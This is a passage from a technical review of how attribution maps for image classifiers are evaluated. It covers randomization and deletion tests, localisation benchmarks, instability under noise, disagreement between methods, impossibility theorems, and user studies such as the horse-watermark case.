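Here A(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, M_t is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given image x. Adebayo and colleagues' weight test covers only natural tasks, such as recognising digits.

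For an artificial task, Yona and Greenfeld delete half of the digit in some pictures and train a network to detect whether anything is missing. Guided backpropagation passes the test because, for an intact digit, its map for this network clearly differs from its map for a random network. They conclude that the requirement that the maps differ is sound but too weak to favour the plain gradient over guided backpropagation.

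Their evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. The other objection to the method remains. Nie and colleagues found that the map hardly depends on the class chosen, and a map can respond to training without explaining a particular label.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank methods. One reason is that noise gets an excellent result. A common measure of how alike two maps are, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches and includes the factor

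(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random noise every time, the covariance would be zero on average and the similarity close to zero. The method would appear highly sensitive to the network although it had never used it. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so part of their good result may come from speckle.

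Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are randomized. In a network g(φ(x)), φ is the lower part, which keeps its learned weights, and g is the upper part, which is randomized. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the network doesn't either, whatever g computes, so a faithful map should leave that pixel blank before and after randomization. When they kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomized the rest, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) still marked the outline of a fish and left the surface of a lake blank.

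Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights has as many strong inputs as weak ones, and the strong ones are three times as large. If the strong inputs' total contribution is positive, the weak inputs' total exceeds it only about 10% of the time.

Some networks barely change when one layer is randomized. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, whose residual connections let signals bypass individual layers, and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. An attribution map that changed completely would misdescribe such a network.

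One study compared an occlusion test with a weight test on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. The occlusion test replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but the latter three did better on the weight test.

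This reversal doesn't settle which test is right. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that partly blurred pictures are implausible inputs and that replacing pixels with something other than a blur could give different results. Blurring mainly removes edges and texture, and guided backpropagation marks edges whatever the network has learned, so the occlusion test may favour it. Five of the paper's six authors also helped introduce LRP, though their argument about the lower layers holds for any attribution method that gives little credit to pixels the network ignores.

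They recommend using randomization only to test whether a map responds to the network at all. A method still fails this test if its map stays the same when every layer is random, because no learned lower layers remain to explain the similarity.

### Removing the marked pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues popularised two tests that use only a map's ranking of pixels or patches and ignore the sizes of the attributions. Deletion starts from the full image and removes the highest-ranked patches first, recording the class probability after each step. If the network relies on those patches, the probability should fall quickly and the area under the probability curve should be small. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a good map should give a large area.

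The toy classifier shows that the two tests can disagree even when nothing is wrong with the images. The table uses the score instead of a probability. Removing a region means setting it to 0, and the area is computed with straight lines between the steps.

| Order of regions | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (low is good) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
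| a, b, c | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.92 | 0, 1, 1, 1.5 | 0.92 |
| a, c, b | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 | 1.08 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.08 |
| c, a, b | 1.5, 1, 1, 0 | 0.92 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.92 |

The order a, c, b is the best of the three for insertion and the worst for deletion. Restoring either a or b adds their shared point to the score, but the point is lost only when both are removed. A map that ranks two such regions far apart therefore does well on insertion and badly on deletion.

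With real networks, the probability may also drop because the fill is unfamiliar. ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on images that contain the fill, the fill is no longer unfamiliar to it. Several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking on this test.

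Because ROAR retrains the network, it measures how much information the remaining pixels contain about the label, which can differ from what the original network used. Suppose two regions carry the same information and the original network uses only one of them. If ROAR removes that region, the new network can learn to use the other and lose no accuracy, so the region that a correct map marked appears unimportant.

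A fixed fill colour can also leak information. If a map traces the outline of a flute and every removed pixel turns grey, the new network can learn to recognise the grey flute. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), later work found that fixed fills could distort the results, which led to methods such as ROAD, whose replacements stay closer to the images a network normally receives. ROAD still requires a plausible replacement, and a realistic fill can restore the information that was removed.

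### How the replacement changed the result on breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much these settings matter in a medical case. They trained a vision transformer to distinguish between no lesion, a benign lesion and a malignant one on breast MRI scans, then ran deletion and insertion on 116 test samples, changing 5% of the image at each step. They tested seven attribution methods, including variants of two described earlier. Gradient attention rollout incorporates gradients into attention rollout, so its map depends on the class. HiResCAM multiplies feature maps by gradients position by position, whereas Grad-CAM averages the gradients first.

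The comparison covers four ways to remove a patch. Two fill it with black or white, using values far outside the range of the scans. A third fills it with the scan's lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the patch, so it needs no replacement pixels. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better.

| Ranking of patches | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
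|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, every method performs about as well as a random ranking, and HiResCAM does slightly worse. With attention masking, all three methods are clearly better than random. The black fill probably hides any difference between good and bad maps because a few extremely dark patches ruin the prediction wherever they are. A researcher who used only the black fill could have concluded that none of the maps was informative.

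Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that the order of the two best methods changes with the fill. The two methods' 95% intervals overlap in every column, so this change could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the fill affects how well the test separates good maps from random ones.

Whether a map depends on the class had a larger effect. Attention rollout gives the same map for every class, which puts it at a disadvantage when the test measures one class's probability. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps from each class-specific method over the three classes. Under attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than attention rollout's 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from information about the class.

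Attention masking is the cleanest of the four options, but it works only for transformers. The classifier was also right on just 57% of the test samples. Poolpol and colleagues reasonably point out that a map should reflect a weak model as faithfully as a strong one, but they don't know whether the methods would rank the same with a better classifier.

### Images with a known answer

Researchers can test an attribution map on a task they have designed so that one part of the image determines the label. In one of two such tasks, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit. Each was 99% accurate. Both networks were given the same kind of image, so a correct map should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In the examples they show, both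 the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did this.

The other task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs side by side. One photograph in each pair came from a group of five classes that included espresso, the other from a group that included baboon, and the label was always the class from the espresso group. After the network was trained on these pairs, both methods marked the espresso and left the baboon mostly blank. They marked both halves when the network was random or had been trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs.

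Some tests use synthetic datasets. FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains computer-drawn birds made of separate parts. A researcher can redraw a bird without its beak, leaving no grey patch, and measure how the classifier's score changes. CLEVR-XAI uses artificial scenes in which the designers know which objects matter.

These answers hold only if the network solved the task as intended. At 99% accuracy, the digit network almost certainly uses the digit. The network for the photograph pairs was right about 77% of the time, so it may have relied on something else for some pictures. The known answer also identifies only the espresso, not which part of the cup the network used, so a map can pass by marking any part of the right half. A method that works on drawn birds may fail on photographs or on another kind of network. In their paper on HiLRP, Nishankar and colleagues note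 that researchers have mostly used FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI to test convolutional networks.

### A benchmark across thirteen methods and eight networks

Researchers often use the object's position in place of the known answer. In an August 2026 preprint, Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods this way on eight backbones, the network designs that turn an image into features. They used 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with an exact outline for each labelled object.

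In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value falls inside the rectangle around the object. A randomly chosen point hits 61% of the time, because the rectangles cover 59% of the image on average. Grad-CAM hit 98% of the time on ResNet-50. On EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with linear attention, it hit 55% of the time, less often than random points.

A map whose peak is near the centre can easily pass the pointing game. Eight of the eleven methods that run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92. Nishankar and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure, the share of the map's total value that lies inside the object's exact outline. A uniform map would score 0.18, because the outlines cover 18% of the image on average. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad. Like SmoothGrad, VarGrad adds noise to the image, but it records the variance of the gradients instead of their average.

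| Backbone | Grad-CAM: peak in rectangle | Grad-CAM: share in outline | VarGrad: peak in rectangle | VarGrad: share in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
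| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's pointing scores were perfect, but its maps put only 51% to 60% of their value inside the object's outline. No method exceeded 60% on any backbone, though Nishankar and colleagues computed this outline measure for only six of the 13 methods, none of them covering methods. The measure also penalises coarse maps. The average object fills about nine cells of a 7 by 7 grid, so a Grad-CAM map spills over the outline even if it marks the right cells.

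Neither measure tests faithfulness directly. If a network recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon, a faithful map marks the spoon and loses points for missing the jar. A map can also score well without depending on the image or the network. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues tried a fixed blob in the centre of the picture, and it beat every attribution method on two other common localisation measures, average precision and overlap with the object.

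Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by localization on each backbone and correlated the rankings to test whether a method that works on one backbone works on others. The average correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because many methods are nearly tied on ResNet-50 and a small difference in score can move a method several places. But Grad-CAM's fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom is too large to be explained by noise. A good result on ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence for using a method on a newer transformer.

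Running time was also a poor predictor of quality. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image and SmoothGrad took 0.02 seconds, yet SmoothGrad had the best average rank for localization.

A statistical test found no consistent difference between methods (p = 0.57) on faithfulness correlation, the benchmark's direct measure of faithfulness. To compute it, the benchmark covers a random set of pixels, adds up their attributions, records how much the output changes, and repeats this many times. If the attributions are faithful, the sums should correlate with the changes. Across all methods and backbones, the average correlation lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while results for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23.

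The HiLRP paper explains the result by saying that modern networks hardly react when a small region disappears, so an accurate map has no effect to predict. The settings alone may account for much of the result. Each trial covered 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and each correlation came from 20 trials. With 20 trials, correlations between two unrelated quantities would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, the same spread that Nishankar and colleagues observed. They also took absolute values of every map before evaluating it, so pixels that raise the score and pixels that lower it counted alike. The result rules out this version of the test, but a version with larger regions, more trials and signed maps might distinguish the methods.

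A related measure, faithfulness estimate, covers pixels in order of their attributions. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The differences between methods were not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Nishankar and colleagues propose replacing faithfulness correlation with a comparison between maps and Shapley values estimated for segments of the image. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP's rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.417 and Grad-CAM's was 0.077, which is consistent with Grad-CAM's poor localization on that model. On Swin, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.528 and 0.515. The comparison used 50 images. Shapley values depend on what fills the covered segments, so they are a useful additional check but not a definitive one.

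The benchmark used a single random seed, so it doesn't show how much methods that rely on random noise or masks vary between runs. Its backbones range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so some differences between designs may come from size. The number of images is also uncertain. The HiLRP paper reports most of the same pointing scores but gives 100 images, not 1,000, as the sample for its full comparison. Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 is clearly below the 0.61 for random points if the sample was 1,000 images, but the difference is little more than one standard error if it was 100. The drop from Grad-CAM's 0.98 on ResNet-50 is clear with either number.

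## Unstable and conflicting maps, and proofs of what they cannot show

A map that explains a prediction should stay the same if the picture and the classifier's behaviour stay the same. Yet some maps change when software stores the same picture using different numbers, and many change after faint noise that does not alter the predicted label. Two methods can also give conflicting maps for the same prediction. For some popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a theorem limits what anyone can infer from the map about the classifier's behaviour near the image.

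### The same picture with different numbers

Software can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this freedom to test attribution methods. They shifted every input by a constant m and adjusted the first layer to compensate. A unit that used to compute w · x + b now receives x + m, so its bias becomes b − w · m:

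w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the two networks give the same scores for corresponding images. Their gradients are also the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the maps should match too, a requirement they call input invariance.

The toy classifier shows which methods meet this requirement. If brightness is stored on a scale from −1 to 0, the image (0.4, 0.4, 0) becomes (−0.6, −0.6, −1), and its score is still 0.8.

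| Method | Brightness from 0 to 1 | Brightness from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| Gradient times input | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | (−0.6, −0.6, −0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

Gradient times input treats 0 as "nothing there", so regions a and b go from supporting the score to opposing it. An all-zero baseline is black in one column and white in the other, so the two maps in that row show contributions relative to different reference images.

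Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits and a network that was 98.3% accurate. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps did not change, but those from gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation did. Integrated Gradients maps changed with an all-zero baseline but not with a black one. SmoothGrad maps changed only when those of the method being averaged did. The test is also weak, since guided backpropagation passed it but failed the randomization tests.

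Integrated Gradients produces the same map if the baseline shifts by exactly the same amounts as the image. A uniform black baseline did not do this when the shift differed from pixel to pixel, so the map changed. The fault therefore lies in the baseline, not the integration. It is easy to choose the wrong baseline because image software often subtracts the average colour before classification, after which zero represents the average colour instead of black.

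### Faint noise

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of the gradient map, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

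The maps kept their overall shape under random noise, and most of the change was in small patches. Two unrelated maps of about 50,000 pixels would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, so an overlap of nearly 30% still reflects a real resemblance. Changes designed to disturb the map altered it far more. They did not change the predicted label, but they could move the brightest area to a part of the picture that no person would consider relevant. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

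Methods that don't use gradients have the same problem. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added slight noise to handwritten digits. The predicted probability barely changed, but the maps from LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive method, which the paper attributes to LIME's use of a few large segments. Random sampling may also have caused some of LIME's variation.

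A gradient map changes quickly wherever the score's slope does. In the toy classifier, the image (0.49, 0.49, 1) has a gradient of (1, 1, 0.5). Brightening a and b by 0.02 each gives (0.51, 0.51, 1), where a + b is above the cap and the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5). The score rises only from 1.48 to 1.5 and the label stays "yes", but two of the three regions disappear from the map. Integrated Gradients from a black baseline hardly changes, going from (0.49, 0.49, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because it averages the gradient over the whole path from the baseline to the image.

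Both gradient maps in this example are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues say that in their own results, too, each map accurately gives the network's sensitivity at the input it was computed for, and that the fragility comes from the network, not the attribution method. This distinction makes little difference to a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy.

Deliberate manipulation can also make a model show misleading maps with almost no change in its predictions, as Sarpong and Commey note.

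### Steadier maps through training

If the network causes the instability, a different way of training it might help. Bhusal and colleagues work out the connection for a network with a single layer, f(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth activation function. The gradient map is H′(w · x) w, and when the input changes from x to x′, the map changes by at most

max |H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

The second derivative H″ measures how fast the slope changes, so reducing the curvature or shrinking the weights limits how far noise can alter the map. The bound doesn't cover deep networks, but it suggests that training should aim for low curvature or small weights.

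Their experiments partly support the idea. Noise that left the prediction unchanged altered the maps of ordinary networks most. Adversarial training made the maps steadier, and blurring the internal feature maps made them steadier still, especially on the photographs of ImageNette. In a test that removes highly ranked pixels, the maps were about as faithful as before, and in some cases more so.

Relative to changes in the class scores, however, adversarial training made the maps less stable. For gradient maps on ImageNette, this instability rose from 2.74 to 2.88, and blurring lowered it to 2.77. In the main comparison, the blurred networks never did as well as ordinary ones. One possible reason is that adversarial training makes the scores less sensitive. The measure divides the change in the map by the change in the scores, so it can rise even if the map changes less than before.

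The choice of blur also mattered. On clothing pictures, a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, did better than ordinary training for gradient maps (10.01 against 11.03) but much worse for Integrated Gradients (11.94 against 7.26). Bhusal and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a gradient map made them trust the classification. The average was 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.14 for blurred, adversarially trained ones. The cleaner maps came from the less accurate classifiers, so these ratings are poor evidence that the extra trust was deserved.

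### Different methods, different answers

Even when the network is stable and the image is unaltered, a user has to choose among explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

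The interviewees rarely compared the attributions themselves, and 24 of them considered the numbers from different methods incomparable. They looked at which features came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

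|top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k

Rank agreement is stricter, because a shared feature counts only if it has the same position in both lists.

Accurate calculations can still disagree. The table explains the toy image (1, 0.8, 1), with black as the baseline and as the fill.

| Method | a | b | c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | c, then a and b tied |
| Occlusion | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | c, a, b |
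| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.5 | a, c, b |
| Shapley values | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | a, c, b |

Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both rank a and c in the top two, so their feature agreement for k = 2 is 1. Their rank agreement is 0 because they put the two in opposite order. Occlusion measures how much the score drops when one region is blacked out, while Integrated Gradients divides the total score increase from a black image to the actual image among all the regions.

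Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and eight kinds of model, including a convolutional network for images. They report that the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. In an online study, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

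These figures show that disagreement is common, but they don't apply directly to heatmaps. The interviewees typically checked the top five or ten features, which makes sense for named quantities such as salary and credit score, but two heatmaps can rank different pixels highest while marking the same part of a dog.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. But agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. On the toy image (1, 1, 1), the gradient and single-region occlusion agree perfectly, and both leave a and b blank.

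Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path or the definition of an absent feature. They think the question "which map is correct?" is usually ill-posed, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. Alternatively, researchers could first state their question about the model, and then find out whether they can answer it with a map.

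### A map as the answer to a yes-or-no question

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether, near a given input, raising a feature raises the model's output, and whether the output responds to that feature at all. The second question matters for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties.

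- **Complete**: the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output, averaged if the baseline is a distribution of images.
- **Linear**: if the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature's attribution is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties under mild conditions on the model, and so does the version of SHAP that fills in missing features from a reference distribution.

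For any model that is a sum of this kind, these properties together require a feature's attribution to equal its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the baseline. The attribution contains no other information about the function, so it does not show whether the function is rising or falling at the input.

The model f(x) = 0.75x² − x has a single feature. Its output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and −0.25 at the input x = 1, so an attribution method that satisfies completeness must assign the feature −0.25. But the slope, 1.5x − 1, is +0.5 at x = 1, so a slightly larger x raises the output, to about −0.19 at x = 1.1. A user who sees the negative attribution might expect the output to fall. The function falls until x = 2/3 and then rises, while the attribution depends only on the outputs at the baseline and the input.

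To cover every way of using a map, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the model's output rises as the feature increases near the given input, and the alternative that it falls. A test is any rule that takes the attributions and gives a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, and two numbers describe its quality.

- **Specificity** is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all models for which it is true.
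- **Sensitivity** is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all models for which the alternative is true.

The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any test based on its attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the map and flips a coin has a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5, and one who always rejects has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both reach the limit, so no rule for reading the map can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule detects each falling model at least 90% of the time, it gets some rising models right at most 10% of the time.

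### Opposite models with equal attributions

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. Inside a small interval around the input, the model can have whatever behavior the user is testing for. Outside it, the model follows a straight line with the slope needed to give the required total.

The table defines three such models for an input of 1, a baseline of 0 and an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. Each model is a straight line between neighbouring columns.

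| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Attribution at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Any test that uses only the attribution gives the same result for all three models. If it keeps "rising" for the first model, it also keeps it for the second. It also can't detect that the third doesn't respond to the feature near the input. The construction also works in reverse, giving two models that behave identically near the input but have any two attributions.

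The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the interval, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions like those in the table, as the class of ReLU networks of moderate size does. The theorem would fail for linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere.

### Trained networks

A proof about all possible models does not show whether training produces networks like the falling or flat one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets (five tables and three collections of small images). They explained 20 test examples per network and asked both kinds of question. To find the true answers, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output.

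Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing, even though the networks were 80% to 99% accurate. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simpler, so that the slope at one point better predicts the network's behaviour nearby.

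The image experiments used a demanding and rather unusual test because they treated each pixel as a feature, whereas people generally read a map for regions. The software estimated SHAP values by blocking out groups of pixels, so the attributions described groups, while the test concerned individual pixels. The version of LIME fitted a linear model to noisy copies of the image, without the usual segments. The experiments are strong evidence against using a single pixel's attribution to predict what changing that pixel would do, but weaker evidence about whether a bright patch identifies an important part of the picture.

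### How far the theorem reaches

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures here, so one badly behaved model is enough to lower them. The theorem rules out a guarantee across a rich class of models, but an attribution can still be informative about a particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed how often the sign is wrong in a simpler setting, using functions of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For baselines that average to zero and whose nth powers average between 0.5 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the functions. With a single baseline of 0, as in the worked example, and n = 2, the sign is wrong when a is between 0.5 and 1, or about 15% of the time.

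The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably distinguish a feature that affects the output from one that hardly does, provided the change is small enough, and how small depends on the network. At the toy image (0.49, 0.49, 1), the gradient stops being accurate once a and b have each brightened by 0.01.

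Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose a user wants to know whether any change of up to δ in one feature can move the output by at least ε, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. The user tries n random values and concludes that the feature matters if the output moves. This test never accuses a feature that has no effect, and its sensitivity is

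1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Twenty-two evaluations give a sensitivity of 90% if 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of 10 pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time. Occlusion and the other covering methods also query the model directly, but with far fewer evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has established mathematically when such methods are reliable.

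Fokkema and colleagues proved in 2022 that attribution methods whose output varies continuously with the input can fail to show how to change a decision near the boundary between two labels, because the best direction of change can reverse abruptly there. Han and colleagues showed that every method based on altered inputs has some neighbourhood in which its explanation doesn't match the model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, preprint, May 2026) extends the question to retraining. It covers rankings of features by overall importance to a model when some features are strongly correlated. Two equally accurate models can then rely on different members of a correlated pair. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to reverse when retraining switches from one to the other, so it can't also be stable unless it leaves the pair tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend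 averaging over many retrained models and reporting such ties. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Caraker and colleagues say Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is wrong, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Caraker and colleagues' own theorem concerns overall rankings across retrained models and doesn't directly apply to a map of one image from one network. Retraining may well move attribution between neighbouring pixels, because they are strongly correlated, but confirming this would need a separate test on image classifiers.

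## What people learn from attribution maps

An attribution map can help people even if it doesn't meet a mathematical guarantee. Researchers have tested whether maps help by giving people maps and a task, such as deciding whether a classifier is fit for use or predicting when it will be wrong. Maps have helped specialists find serious faults, but in studies with larger groups of users, the benefits were modest or absent.

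### The horse classifier and the photographer's tag

The best-known success involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on it, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that describes small patches of a greyscale image, summarises the descriptions as one long vector and passes it to a linear model.

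Both classifiers recognised horses very accurately, but they relied on different parts of the picture. The neural network's map from layer-wise relevance propagation marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map marked the lower left corner of the photograph, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs came from the website Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so high test accuracy did not reveal that the Fisher vector classifier was relying on the tag.

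Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's label from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the map because they measure the tag's effect directly, but the map showed the team what to edit. Researchers call a model that relies on this kind of cue a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that, around 1900, seemed able to count but was reacting to its questioner.

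The neural network also had a fault. It needed square inputs, so software padded the borders of each photograph, and the network learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by this padding, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. The team missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. They found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes a map for every image in a class and groups similar maps, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

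Fisher vector classifiers are now obsolete, but newer models also rely on spurious features. Later work found a neural network that detected hip fractures partly from the type of X-ray scanner. The horse case had no comparison group. Nobody measured how many people would have noticed the tag in the maps, or how many would have found it just by looking through the horse pictures.

### Faults that nobody suspects

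*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested whether attribution maps reveal a spurious feature to someone who doesn't already suspect it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and name dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave every image of one class a spurious feature: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

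To check whether a network relied on the mark, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how many the network then placed in the marked class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of the images switched to that class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every mark and class.

All the images contain the tag. The table compares their maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, and a value of 1 would mean a perfect match.

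| Method | Bone age, network uses tag | Bone age, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag both when the network uses it and when the network ignores it, and on dog photographs the difference is very small. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault until someone edits the image to check, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. No method reliably showed that the network depended on the blurred background.

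A user who doesn't suspect a tag may never look at an image that contains one. On tag-free hand X-rays, maps from spurious and normal networks differed considerably for three of the methods, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, but less for guided backpropagation, at 0.75. An ordinary user, however, has no second network for comparison, and speckled maps from any two separately trained networks are likely to differ.

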